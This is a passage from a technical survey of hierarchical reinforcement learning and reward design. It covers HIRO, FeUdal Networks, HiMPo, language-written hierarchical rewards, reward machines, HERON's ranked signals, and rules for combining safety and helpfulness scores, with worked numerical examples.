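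In all of Levy and colleagues' tasks, three levels did better than two, and two did better than a flat learner that also used substituted goals. Two-level HAC also beat HIRO on three simulated robot tasks, but HIRO does not substitute goals in this way, so these tests don't isolate the difference between their ways of relabelling subgoals. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared relabelling methods within one system on a U-shaped ant maze. Both HIRO's and HAC's methods sped up learning, and HIRO's did better.

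### FeUdal Networks: a worker with two rewards

HIRO's worker depends entirely on the manager for its reward. Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, had taken what they called a softer approach a year earlier. In their system, FuN, the worker maximises

R + αRᴵ,

where R is the return from the task, Rᴵ is the return from following the manager's goals, and α sets the weight of the second.

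A goal in FuN is a direction rather than a destination. The worker's reward is the cosine of the angle between the goal and the robot's or game character's actual movement, averaged over the last ten steps. The cosine is 1 for movement in the goal's direction, 0 for movement at a right angle to it and −1 for movement in the opposite direction. If the goal points east and the movement is 3 units east and 4 units north, the cosine is 0.6. The manager learns the representation of the state in which these directions are defined, which is useful for video games where the input is an image.

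The two rewards can conflict. Suppose a key worth 1 point lies in roughly the opposite direction from the goal, so that fetching it has a cosine of −0.8. With α = 0.5, the worker gains 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 for fetching the key, so it has a reason to do so. A worker that received only the manager's reward would get −0.8 for fetching the key, so it would leave it. The mixed reward protects the system from some of the manager's mistakes, but it also makes the worker less reliable at carrying out commands.

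The manager learns from the direction in which the agent actually moved. If the result was better than expected, the update turns the manager's goal towards that direction, and if it was worse, away from it:

change in g_t ∝ A × ∇cos(s_{t+c} − s_t, g_t),

where A is the manager's advantage and c is its horizon of ten steps. This assumes that the worker will eventually follow the directions it receives, which its extra reward encourages.

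Vezhnevets and colleagues tested FuN on Atari games against a flat network with about the same number of parameters. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, FuN solved the first room in fewer than 200 million observations and later scored up to 2,600 points. The flat network took more than 300 million observations to solve the room and stayed at 400 points until about 900 million. The flat network did better on Alien, and also on Seaquest and Breakout when it discounted later rewards more heavily. The learning curves average the best five of 100 runs with different settings, so they are a poor guide to a typical run.

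A version of FuN that trained the worker only on the manager's reward did worse than the full system but better than the other variants in that comparison. A high α went with higher scores on Gravitar and Amidar, while a lower α could work better on other games.

### The 2018 ant results

Nachum and colleagues compared HIRO with earlier methods on four ant tasks. Besides the maze, they used Ant Push, where the robot has to push a block out of its way from the correct side; Ant Fall, where it has to push a block into a chasm and walk across; and Ant Gather, where it collects apples and avoids bombs. The table shows the best policy's score within 10 million steps, averaged over ten runs. The first three columns are success rates, and the last is apples minus bombs.

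| Method | Maze | Push | Fall | Gather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIRO | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 3.02 |
| FuN (approximation) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| SNN4HRL | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.92 |
| VIME | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.42 |

SNN4HRL first trains a set of varied skills and then learns to choose among them, while VIME is a flat method designed for exploration. FuN's code was not available, so the HIRO team added its main ideas to their own system. The zero scores from this version are therefore weak evidence about the original FuN, which was built for games with images. Much of the failure came from basing subgoals on a learned representation instead of raw observations. With that change, the system made almost no progress, as the worker had no clear signal at the start of training.

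The researchers also tested HIRO with parts removed. Without relabelling, it still did quite well on the simpler tasks but clearly worse on Push and Fall. In another version, they trained the worker for two million steps on random subgoals and then froze it. Freezing the worker removes non-stationarity completely but hurt performance on the harder navigation tasks, probably because the robot needs different skills in places it has not yet visited. On Gather, where the same movements work throughout, the frozen worker did better than full HIRO, which suggests the relabelling was still imperfect. A single flat policy made almost no progress on any of the tasks.

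### How much of the benefit was exploration

The last result is surprising because a flat policy, which chooses an action at every step, could in principle solve all of these tasks. The robot observes everything it needs, and a flat policy can do anything a hierarchy can. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) tries to explain the difference using Ant Maze, Ant Push and two tasks in which the ant pushes a small block to a target.

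A hierarchy might help with training, because the manager makes fewer decisions and its choices are easier to evaluate than joint torques. It might also help with exploration. Random torques tend to cancel out and leave the robot near where it started, while a random subgoal that lasts ten steps can send it somewhere new.

To separate these explanations, the researchers trained a flat learner alongside HIRO. Each batch of training data drew 70% from the flat learner's own attempts and 30% from HIRO's. The flat learner could therefore benefit from HIRO's exploration without having a hierarchy. It performed about as well as HIRO on three tasks and slightly worse on Ant Maze.

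The flat learner also needed multi-step rewards. Each update adds up several rewards, three in the best setting here, before adding an estimate of future value, whereas ordinary Q-learning uses only one reward. Credit therefore reaches earlier actions faster. With this change, the flat learner got nearly all the training benefit of the hierarchy, but a flat learner with multi-step rewards and without HIRO's data made almost no progress.

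Nachum and colleagues then tried to get the same exploration without a manager. One method, Explore & Exploit, trains one flat policy on the task and another to reach random goals. At regular intervals, it gives control of the robot to the task policy with probability 0.8 or the goal policy with probability 0.2. The other method, Switching Ensemble, trains five flat policies on the task and switches among them at random. Each method matched the hierarchical methods on three of the four tasks. Explore & Exploit fell short on the hardest block task, and Switching Ensemble fell short on Ant Push. Switching policies after several steps was almost always better than switching after every step.

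The researchers concluded that most of the benefit came from exploration. They note that in 2008, Jong and colleagues also found exploration to be a key benefit of options in small grid worlds. But the type of exploration matters, since VIME had failed on Ant Maze and Ant Push the year before. Explore & Exploit still rewards one of its policies for reaching goals, as HIRO does, but it drops the manager that learns which goals to set.

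The finding applies to a narrow set of conditions. All four tasks used the same robot, the manager always acted at fixed intervals, and the researchers supplied the x and y coordinates as the subgoals. They did not test whether a worker's skills transfer to new tasks, although such transfer was Dietterich's main reason for wanting subtasks that did not depend on their parent.

de Vries, Moerland and Plaat (2022), in *On Credit Assignment in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, found that hierarchy can also help with training itself. They used tables of values, which rule out generalisation between states, and set up their tests to remove any advantage in exploration. Their method builds on HAC's hindsight records. If the manager's subgoals can last up to five steps, the state the agent has just reached could have been a valid subgoal from any of the previous five states. One update can therefore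 link it to all five, whatever actions came in between. Hierarchical learners still did better than comparable flat ones. This does not contradict the 2019 result, which concerned neural networks on robot tasks, but it shows that the result does not hold for every hierarchy.

### HiMPo: paying the worker with the manager's advantage

HIRO and FuN both need a designer to choose how to measure whether a worker follows a command. HIRO uses a distance, and FuN uses an angle. *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzi, Alippi and Cini, 2025) avoids this choice. It presents HiMPo, a system that controls a team of agents. A manager sends goals to sub-managers, and each sub-manager sends goals to several workers. A lower level receives more reward when the level above it does better than expected.

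The manager's reward for a goal is the average amount that the workers under the chosen sub-manager earn from the environment while the goal lasts. Its advantage is

A = r + γV(next) − V(now),

where V is the manager's estimate of future return. The sub-manager receives an equal share of this advantage for each of its own decisions, plus whatever the worker it directed earned in the meantime. The worker receives an equal share of the sub-manager's advantage for each action and nothing directly from the environment.

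Suppose the manager's goal lasts ten steps, the sub-manager makes two decisions of five steps each, and the manager's advantage is 4. Each decision gets half of that advantage, or 2. If the worker also earns 3 from the environment in the first five steps, the sub-manager's reward for its first decision is 2 + 3 = 5. If the sub-manager's estimate of future return falls from 20 to 18, its advantage, ignoring discounting, is 5 + 18 − 20 = 3. This is divided equally among the worker's five actions, so each gets 0.6. Within those five steps, HiMPo gives useful and useless actions the same credit, as GRPO does with the tokens of an attempt.

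Marzi and colleagues prove that each level's reward is aligned with the team's task, meaning that if the other levels stay fixed, a policy that maximises its own level's return also maximises the agents' return from the environment. The proof uses the same cancellation as potential-based shaping, which makes the advantages over an episode add up to the return minus the estimated value of the starting state. That estimate comes from the old policies, so it is constant and does not affect which new policy is best.

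For the lower levels, the proof also requires discount factors close to 1 and goals that do not last too long. All agents must have the same kinds of observations and actions and the same reward function. For hierarchies of more than two levels, the proof also assumes that the agents are cooperating. In practice, the researchers train all levels at the same time to save data, which violates the condition that the other levels stay fixed. They cite earlier experiments in which this did no harm, but the theorem does not cover it. The theorem also does not establish whether a level will find its best policy.

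One experiment compared HiMPo with several flat methods in a foraging game with ten agents. An agent can consume a resource for its own reward or deliver it to a fixed place, which makes the episode last longer for everyone. On the easy version, all the methods reached high returns. On the hard version, only the agents trained with HiMPo learned to cooperate, while the others pursued individual reward. A hierarchical structure alone was not enough, since two other hierarchical systems also failed. They passed information through a hierarchy but trained a single shared policy on the environment's reward.

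The researchers also tested FuN's idea of giving workers the environment's reward as well as the manager's. On the easy version, this raised the average return from 1,467 to 1,682, though results varied widely between runs. On the hard version, it cut the return from 1,168 to 381, about what workers achieved with the environment's reward alone. The task's reward had helped FuN's single worker, but here it favoured consuming resources immediately over keeping the episode going. In a separate exploration task with seven robots, the same change made little difference, with scores of 121 and 117.

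## Writing a separate reward for each level from a language instruction

HIRO's worker earns its reward for getting close to a subgoal, whatever route it takes. People who use a household robot often care about the route and the order of work as well. Qian and colleagues study such a case in iTHOR, a simulator of household rooms. A robot has to carry two apples and two eggs from a table to a sink, one at a time. The task reward is +10 for each item in the sink and −0.1 for each step. The robot should also follow two instructions in plain English:

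- After placing an item in the sink, fetch an item of the other type if any are left on the table.
- Stay at least 1.5 metres from a stool while fetching or placing an egg. There is no need to avoid the stool with an apple.

The alternation rule concerns the manager's choice of the next subtask, while the stool rule concerns how the worker carries one out.

### One reward for the order of subtasks and one for their execution

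Qian and colleagues define a reward function for each level. The low-level reward r_L(s, o, a) is what the worker receives for action a in state s while it carries out subtask o. The high-level reward r_H(o⁻, s, o) is what the manager receives for choosing subtask o in state s when the previous subtask was o⁻. Each has a fixed part and a part that encodes the instruction:

r_L(s, o, a) = r_p(s, o, a) + r̃_L(s, o, a),

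r_H(o⁻, s, o) = r_opt(s, o) + r̃_H(o⁻, s, o).

Here r_p is the pseudo-reward for completing the subtask, and r_opt is the expected task reward while the subtask runs. A new instruction changes only the parts marked with a tilde.

For the kitchen task, a language model wrote a worker program that subtracts 2 from the reward whenever the current subtask involves an egg and the robot is within 1.5 metres of the stool. The manager program it wrote adds 8 when the robot sets out for a different type of item from the last one placed, and subtracts 2 when the robot sets out for the same type while the other is still available.

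Qian and colleagues call the general problem hierarchical reward design. It extends the reward design problem of Singh and colleagues from single reward functions to pairs. The language version adds an instruction as input, and the method that writes the rewards cannot measure fitness until training is over.

### What a reward on state and action alone can express

The usual alternative is a flat reward, which depends only on the state and the action. Suppose the sink holds one apple and one egg, and the robot stands beside it with nothing in its gripper. The robot should now fetch an apple if the egg went in last, or an egg if the apple did. The simulator's state records whether each item is on the table, in the gripper or in the sink, but not the order in which they arrived. A flat reward must therefore give the same value to picking up an apple in both cases. The high-level reward also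 depends on o⁻, so it can give +8 if the egg went in last and −2 if the apple did.

The stool rule causes a similar problem. When the robot crosses the room with an empty gripper, the state does not show whether it is heading for an egg or an apple. A flat reward therefore has to penalise the stool on both trips or on neither, but r_L depends on the current subtask, so it can penalise the stool on only one of them.

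Qian and colleagues prove from constructions like these that two-level rewards are strictly more expressive than flat ones. The proof depends on what the state records. If the designer adds the last item to the state, the two histories lead to different states, and an ordinary reward on state and action can separate them. They make this addition for the manager, which learns over pairs (o⁻, s). On those pairs, r_H is an ordinary reward in which the action is the choice of subtask. Likewise, r_L is an ordinary reward once the worker's state includes the current subtask. The gap in expressiveness comes from the variables each reward function can use, so a single reward function with the same variables would close it.

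A flat reward can enforce the alternation rule without memory if any compliant order is acceptable. All four items start on the table, so the reward could favour an apple whenever the sink holds equal numbers of apples and eggs, and an egg otherwise. The robot would then fetch apple, egg, apple, egg, as instructed. However, this reward makes the robot start with an apple even when an egg is closer. It can also fail if the robot takes over a half-finished job. If a person has already put an egg and then an apple in the sink, the reward favours a second apple in a row.

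### From the instruction to two trained policies

Qian and colleagues' method, Language to Hierarchical Rewards (L2HR), turns an instruction into reward programs and trains policies on them:

1. A person divides the instruction into a part for the worker and a part for the manager, and puts each into its own prompt. The prompt also describes the task and the rough size of its rewards, lists the available subtasks and actions, and includes the parts of the simulator's code that define the state. It leaves out the code for the task reward.
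2. The language model writes eight candidate programs for the worker's added reward.
3. A static check discards programs that do not compile or that use variables outside the permitted ones.
4. L2HR trains a worker on each remaining program together with the pseudo-reward, and keeps the workers that complete their subtasks often enough.
5. The language model writes eight programs for the manager's added reward, which go through the same check. L2HR pairs each one with a worker from the previous step and trains a manager on it together with the task reward.
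6. L2HR returns every pair of programs, with its trained policies, whose task reward exceeds a threshold.

Both thresholds concern only the task, so a pair of programs that left out the instruction entirely could pass every stage. Detecting the omission would take a person or a hand-written measure.

The size of the added reward also matters. Fetching an item in iTHOR can take 30 steps and incur a 3-point penalty. A bonus of 1 for alternating may not make up for a longer walk, while a bonus well above 10 could matter more than delivering the items. In trials with expert-written rewards, Qian and colleagues found that how well agents followed the alternation rule was highly sensitive to the size of the bonus. They therefore told the language model how long a subtask takes and asked for a bonus well above the step penalties but below the task reward.

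### Results in three simulated domains

The experiments used iTHOR and two other domains. In Rescue World, a robot on a grid delivers food and medical supplies. It should finish delivering one type before starting the other, and avoid danger zones while carrying anything. In Kitchen, a version of the video game Overcooked, an agent making a salad should chop the tomato, then the onion, then the lettuce. Kitchen came with fixed workers, so the language model wrote only the manager's reward.

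For comparison, the same language model, GPT-4o, wrote flat reward programs from the combined instruction. Qian and colleagues added each flat program to the rewards of both levels, so the flat condition also had a manager and a worker. They generated 24 candidates per configuration, in three batches of eight. The table gives the share of policies that reached expert level, the highest possible score on a hand-written measure of how well a policy followed the instruction about order. For the two kinds of generated reward, the rates cover only candidates that completed the task.

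| Domain | Two-level rewards | Flat rewards | Task reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World | 76.92% | 12.50% | 20.00% |
| iTHOR | 87.50% | 0% | 0% |
| Kitchen | 92.86% | 10.00% | 0% |

With at most 24 candidates, the two-level rates must be 10 out of 13 in Rescue World (76.92%) and 13 out of 14 in Kitchen (92.86%). So 11 of the 24 two-level candidates dropped out in Rescue World, and 10 in Kitchen. Out of all 24, the rates are 42% and 54%. The flat rate in Kitchen, where only one candidate implemented the instruction, falls to 4%. Leaving out the failures raises the rates for both methods, but it doesn't create the gap between them. Flat programs also had more syntax errors and more often kept the agent from finishing the task.

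The missing information causes problems in two of the flat programs. The Rescue World program depends on the type of the last delivery, which the state does not contain. It sets this variable to −1, with a comment that the value should come from context. No object has that code, so the program never gives the bonus. The iTHOR program treats the last item as an apple whenever there is an apple in the sink, which is wrong after the sequence apple, egg. It also gives +5 for an attempt to pick something up, without checking whether the attempt succeeds or what the robot picks up. At the start of the task, a worker could earn more from three failed attempts than from the pseudo-reward of 10 for a successful one.

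On the stool rule, two-level rewards reached expert level in 75% of cases, while flat rewards never did. Policies trained on flat rewards had an average penalty of 35.20, compared with 23.38 for policies trained without instruction. Many of the flat programs penalised the stool only when the robot picked up or placed an item, which was too late to choose another route. The gap was much smaller on the danger-zone rule in Rescue World, at 76.92% for two-level rewards and 62.50% for flat ones, because the state there shows whether the robot is carrying something.

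Qian and colleagues also tested rewards written by experts, which removes the language model's mistakes. In Rescue World and iTHOR, every policy trained on the experts' two-level rewards reached the top score on order, and none trained on their flat rewards did. In Kitchen, every policy reached the top score with either kind of reward, because the state shows which ingredients the agent has already chopped and a flat reward can use that information. The large gap between the generated programs in Kitchen must therefore have another cause. A two-level program can refer directly to the subtask "chop onion", while a flat one must determine from map coordinates whether the agent is chopping an onion.

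Two-level rewards therefore helped both by supplying missing information and by making the program easier to write. The experiments in Rescue World and iTHOR do not fully separate these effects, because none gave the flat program the last item as an extra variable. L2HR also started from an instruction that a person had already divided by level, while the flat prompt combined both parts.

For a user study, Qian and colleagues recruited 40 participants online and kept the 30 who passed the attention checks, 15 for Rescue World and 15 for Kitchen. The participants watched videos of policies trained on both kinds of reward, without knowing which was which, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each followed the instruction. In Rescue World, two-level rewards scored 4.64 overall and flat rewards 3.46. The difference was largest for order, at 4.76 against 2.42, while ratings for avoiding danger zones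 were similar. In Kitchen, two-level rewards scored 4.47 for the chopping order and flat rewards 1.70. All the videos showed agents that completed the task. The researchers also supplied the instructions, and it is easier to establish whether an agent follows a given instruction than whether a robot does what its own user had in mind.

### Reward machines: keeping the history in an automaton

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) offers a more systematic way to add history to the state. A reward machine is a small automaton that runs alongside the environment. It has a finite set of states, one of which is the start state, and may have terminal states that end the task. A labelling function identifies which relevant events have just happened, such as an egg arriving in the sink. Given its current state u and the set of events σ, the machine moves to a new state δ_u(u,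 σ) and gives the agent a reward δ_r(u, σ).

The alternation rule needs two machine states, one for each type of item that might have come last. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) writes each edge of such a machine as a current state, a next state, a condition and a reward. With a bonus of 5 for alternating, the edges are:

| Current state | Condition | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last was apple | Egg placed | +5 | Last was egg |
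| Last was apple | Apple placed | 0 | Last was apple |
| Last was egg | Apple placed | +5 | Last was apple |
| Last was egg | Egg placed | 0 | Last was egg |

On all other steps, the machine stays in its current state and gives no reward. If it starts in "last was egg", apple, egg, apple, egg earns 20 and egg, apple, egg, apple earns 15, although both orders follow the instruction. Adding a third state as the start, with no reward for the first item, makes both orders earn 15. The order apple, apple, egg, egg then earns 5.

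The agent's policy takes both the environment state s and the machine state u as input. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that a history-dependent reward in the original environment becomes an ordinary reward on pairs (s, u). Any standard learning algorithm can then train a single policy on it, without a manager. In this example, u gives the policy the same information that o⁻ gives Qian and colleagues' manager.

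The two approaches differ on other instructions. The high-level reward depends only on the last subtask, so it cannot express "do not repeat either of the last two dishes" unless the environment state happens to record them. A reward machine can express this with more states, but its memory is still finite, so it cannot keep an unbounded count. The stool rule is easier to express with two-level rewards. The agent's choice to set out for an egg is not an event in the room, so a standard labelling function would not detect it, and the designer would have to add the chosen subtask as an input.

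Toro Icarte and colleagues designed reward machines mainly to speed up learning. Because the agent can see the whole machine, it can work out what the same step would have earned in a different machine state. For example, if the robot places an egg after an apple, it earns 5. The agent can also work out that the same step would have earned 0 after another egg, so one real step provides a training record for each machine state. Q-learning with these extra records still converges to an optimal policy.

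Another of their methods trains a separate option for each edge and a manager that chooses among them. As in the room with two exits, this can settle on a worse policy. For example, an option for getting coffee goes to the nearest machine, even if another is much closer to the office where the coffee is needed.

### Reward machines from language

Qian and colleagues say that researchers still need to investigate how easily reward machines can be specified from human input, though some work on this already existed. In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the automaton, the code for its labelling function and a short description of each machine state. A second model criticises the draft over several rounds, and a person can correct the result. The policy receives the environment state and a numerical encoding of the description of the current machine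 state, such as "pick up a blue key".

On three difficult grid puzzles with keys and doors, a standard learner with these machines earned nearly the maximum reward, while the same learner without them made no progress. This comparison does not isolate the value of memory, because the machines also rewarded intermediate steps. A more informative test, on up to ten tasks at once, separated the machine's state from its rewards. A policy that received only the rewards struggled because it had no indication of which subgoal was active, and performance with only the state fell quickly as the number of tasks grew. Only the policy that received both maintained its performance on all ten tasks.

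*RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) removes the need for labelling code. A language model lists the relevant events and writes the reward machine, and a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, detects the events in pictures of the environment. In 114 of 120 runs, the generated machine was equivalent to one written by an expert; in the other six, it was malformed. No study has compared these machines with L2HR's programs on the same instructions, so it is unclear which a language model writes more reliably.

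One of their tasks closely resembles the alternation rule. In a first-person 3D environment, the agent has to pick up a ball, then a box, then another ball. Policies trained with a reward machine succeeded in 93% of attempts. The best method without one reached 44%, even though its network had memory. The policies were trained with the experts' reward machines rather than the generated ones, so these success rates do not reflect errors in the generated machines.

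Parac and Ardon also show how much progress estimates can depend on the state. They asked a vision-language model to estimate an agent's progress through the task "reach a triangle, then reach a circle" from images in random order. The correlation between its estimates and the true order was 0.54. It rose to 0.88 when the researchers made objects turn yellow after the agent visited them.

A machine that depends on image recognition can record the history incorrectly if the labels are wrong. Parac and Ardon therefore keep a probability for each machine state instead of assuming that every label is correct. In a robot task that involved opening a drawer and a window, this raised the success rate from 59% to 98%, the same as with perfect labels. In another task, the robot had to close the drawer and window and lock them again, and the vision-language model often failed to recognise that they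 were closed. The success rate was 53%, compared with 97% when the same machine received correct labels.

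## HERON: ranking several rewards by importance

Qian and colleagues wrote separate rewards for a manager and a worker. In many tasks, however, a single policy has to do well on several measures at once. A traffic-light controller should keep queues short, for example, but also limit waiting times and emergency stops. Designers usually combine such measures in a weighted sum,

r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_n z_n,

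where each z is one measure, or feedback signal. Good weights are hard to find because the signals have different scales and affect one another, so a change to one weight often means adjusting the rest. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design*, present HERON, a method that only needs the designer to rank the signals by importance.

### How a ranking becomes a reward

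HERON collects trajectories from a policy and compares them in pairs, starting with the most important signal. If the two trajectories differ on that signal by more than a margin δ, the better one wins. Otherwise, HERON moves on to the next signal, and if no signal separates the two, it discards the pair. Bukharin and colleagues set each margin to the signal's standard deviation in the collected data.

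Suppose queue length ranks first and waiting time second. One controller leaves an average queue of 12 cars and another leaves 14. The difference of 2 is within the margin of 5, so queue length doesn't decide the comparison. Their average waits are 40 and 70 seconds. That difference of 30 exceeds the margin of 20, so the first controller wins on waiting time.

A neural network then learns a reward R from these results, as a reward model in RLHF learns from human comparisons. Its training minimises

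−log σ(R(winner) − R(loser)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the winner's reward is well above the loser's. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on R, and the whole process can repeat with trajectories from the improved policy. Unlike in RLHF, people don't judge individual pairs, because the ranking settles every comparison automatically.

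### Traffic lights

The main test in the 2024 version of the paper was a simulated grid of four intersections, each with its own agent. The six signals were queue length, waiting time, delay, emergency stops, changes of the lights and the number of cars that got through. Earlier researchers had combined them into one measure,

−0.5 × queue − 0.5 × wait − 0.5 × delay − 0.25 × stops − changes + cars through,

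and Bukharin and colleagues used it to judge every controller. One baseline was a weighted sum that also used HERON's ranking, with weights β, β², β³ and so on, and β chosen from ten values between 0.1 and 1. Others trained a separate policy for each signal and combined their choices of action.

HERON did better than every baseline (p < 0.005), including a learner trained directly on the measure used for evaluation. This fits Singh and colleagues' finding that the best reward for a learner need not be the designer's own measure. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that summing the signals can hide a large change in one of them, while HERON can still act on it. The lower-ranked signals also had influence, since each level of the tree decided a roughly similar share of the comparisons.

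Changing the ranking changed the controllers' behaviour. When the number of cars getting through was ranked first, placing queue length, waiting time or delay second improved performance on whichever signal was second. Ranking waiting time low gave unstable results, because the lights could leave a few cars waiting for a long time.

In another test, the speed limit changed halfway through training. The weighted-sum learner performed poorly at its usual learning rate, and a much lower rate made it more stable but slower and less effective. HERON kept its high reward, probably because it depends less on the absolute size of the signals. Its training took 25% longer on average, but an automatic search for good weights needed 5 to 15 times as many tuning runs as HERON.

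### Code generation

For programming problems, HERON ranked the share of tests passed first, then the type of error, then structural similarity to expert solutions. One baseline, CodeRL, assigns fixed rewards: −1 if the program does not compile, −0.6 if it crashes, −0.3 if it fails a test and +1 if it passes them all. The other, a simplified version of PPOCoder, adds a bonus for similarity to expert solutions. All three methods started from the same language model.

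The table gives the percentage of problems solved within a given number of attempts. APPS has 5,000 test problems, while MBPP has 974 simpler ones that the models did not train on.

| Reward | APPS, 1 attempt | APPS, 10 | APPS, 50 | MBPP, 1 attempt | MBPP, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRL | 1.71 | 5.57 | 9.81 | 6.58 | 16.24 |
| PPOCoder | 1.23 | 4.19 | 7.62 | 6.58 | 15.85 |
| HERON | 1.72 | 5.71 | 10.19 | 7.40 | 16.54 |

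HERON beats CodeRL on APPS by a negligible margin with one attempt and by 0.38 points with 50. The gains were statistically significant only for larger numbers of attempts, perhaps because the learned reward can favour a promising program that still fails a test, which encourages more varied solutions. Ranking may not explain the whole gain, because for this task the researchers also brought back some of the hand-set magnitudes that ranking was supposed to avoid. They multiplied the learned reward by α³ for a program that passed every test, α² for one that failed a test and α for one with an error, and tuned α over 1, 2 and 3.

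In a third test, the signals were human ratings of a chatbot's answers, ranked with correctness first and verbosity last. HERON's answers beat those of the starting model in 64.6% of comparisons, against 57.1% for the better of two weighted sums. But HERON and the weighted sums used different training algorithms in this test, so the difference may not be due to the ranking.

HERON also did slightly better than weighted sums on four simulated robots whose signals had no obvious order. On one of them, the half-cheetah, HERON scored only 0.62, while training on the true reward scored 0.94. Bukharin and colleagues recommend HERON only where the signals are easy to measure and someone can rank them. For two signals of nearly equal importance, they suggest swapping the order at random between comparisons.

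### Four ways to combine two scores

HERON's ranking with margins lies between a weighted sum and a strict, or lexicographic, ranking. In a strict ranking, the second signal counts only if the first is exactly tied. Two other options are a gate, which adds lesser rewards once the main score is high enough, and a constraint, which maximises one score while keeping another within a limit.

Suppose a language model can give two replies to a prompt. Reply X scores 0.90 on safety and 0.20 on helpfulness, while reply Y scores 0.85 and 0.90. The choice depends on the rule:

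| Rule | Calculation | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 | X: 0.72 + 0.04 = 0.76; Y: 0.68 + 0.18 = 0.86 | Y |
| Strict ranking, safety first | 0.90 is more than 0.85 | X |
| Ranking with a tolerance of 0.10 | Safety differs by only 0.05, so helpfulness decides | Y |
| Gate: add helpfulness if safety is at least 0.80 | X: 0.90 + 0.20 = 1.10; Y: 0.85 + 0.90 = 1.75 | Y |
| Constraint: average safety of at least 0.87 | Y can make up 60% of replies | Both |

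A weighted sum trades one reward for another at the same rate, whatever the scores are. With these weights, a gain of 0.4 in helpfulness makes up for a loss of 0.1 in safety, even if the loss makes an acceptable reply dangerous. A reply with 0.72 on safety and 1.00 on helpfulness scores 0.776 and also beats X. A larger weight on safety would prevent this trade but could also rule out Y.

GRPO can lose further information when it normalises the sum. If one of two attempts satisfies one criterion and the other satisfies none, their rewards are 1 and 0, and their advantages are +1 and −1. If the better attempt satisfies two criteria, the rewards are 2 and 0, but the advantages are the same. *GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward separately before adding them, which gives +2 and −2 in the second case. It then rescales the totals across the whole batch, which keeps the difference between the two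 cases.

If safety ranks strictly above helpfulness, helpfulness matters only when two replies tie on safety, and scores from neural networks are almost never exactly equal. A reply that scores 0.901 on safety would beat one that scores 0.900 however unhelpful it was, so helpfulness would have almost no influence on training. Small errors in the safety score would also decide many comparisons.

A tolerance fixes this but can make preferences circular. Suppose a third reply, W, refuses outright and scores 0.96 on safety and 0.05 on helpfulness. With a tolerance of 0.10 for both scores, Y beats X and X beats W on helpfulness, but W beats Y on safety because their safety scores differ by 0.11. No reward model can score the three replies in a way that agrees with all these results. If each pair appears equally often in the training data, the loss is lowest when all three replies have the same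 score, so the model learns no preference among them.

*ALARM* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a gate to train language models. A general reward model scores each response, and a response below a threshold receives only this score. A response above the threshold also receives a more specific reward, such as one for factual accuracy. About 30% of the starting model's responses reached the threshold. A sigmoid function makes the specific reward positive, so a response above the threshold always earns more than one below it. For each task, Lai and colleagues chose the specific reward that disagreed least often with the general score, which was factuality for long answers to questions and grammar for translation.

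On question answering, ALaRM had a mean general score of 0.617 and a factuality rate of 0.752, compared with 0.598 and 0.738 for a weighted sum of the same rewards. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, ALaRM won 54% of decided comparisons against the weighted sum, with a standard deviation of about 6 points over three runs. It lost narrowly to training on factuality alone, 49.2% to 50.8%. The gains in translation were also small.

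A gate makes small score differences near the threshold have a large effect on the reward. With a threshold of 0.60 and a specific reward of 0.50, a response that scores 0.59 receives 0.59, while one that scores 0.61 receives 1.11. If the general reward model has a flaw that adds 0.02 points, such as scoring confident phrasing higher, exploiting it can nearly double the reward. In translation, Lai and colleagues also applied the sigmoid to every token, including those with a grammar reward of 0, so above the gate each extra token added some reward. ALaRM's translations were only slightly longer than those from the model trained on the general score, at 37.0 tokens against 36.7.

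**Constraints.** Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked people to judge helpfulness and harmfulness separately. They trained a reward model R on the first set of judgements and a cost model C on the second, with positive costs for harmful responses. Ideally, the language model would maximise R while keeping C at or below zero for every response. Because this is hard to guarantee, they limited the average cost instead:

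maximise E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0,

where d sets how strict the limit is. Training alternates between two steps. One improves the language model on R − λC, and the other raises the multiplier λ when the average cost is over the limit and lowers it when there is room to spare.

This amounts to a weighted sum whose weights change during training. In the example with X and Y, the fixed weights count safety four times as much as helpfulness. The multiplier has to reach 14 to meet an average safety of 0.87. At that value, the two replies are equally good (0.20 + 14 × 0.90 = 0.90 + 14 × 0.85). Dai and colleagues report that three rounds of this training made a 7-billion-parameter model more helpful and less harmful according to human judges, and that the method balanced the two aims better than fixed weights.

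A limit on the average cost still allows individual failures. With d = 0, nine responses at a cost of −1 can offset one at +8, for an average of −0.1. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods that replace the average limit. HC-RLHF uses a safety guarantee that holds with high probability, and RAD uses a condition on the whole distribution of costs. All these methods depend on a learned cost model, which can be wrong about which responses are harmful.

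### Rubrics: many criteria in one score

Answers to medical and scientific questions often have no single correct wording for a program to check. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write a rubric for each question, a list of 7 to 20 criteria based on a reference answer. A second model, the grader, decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is

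r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 otherwise. The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall.

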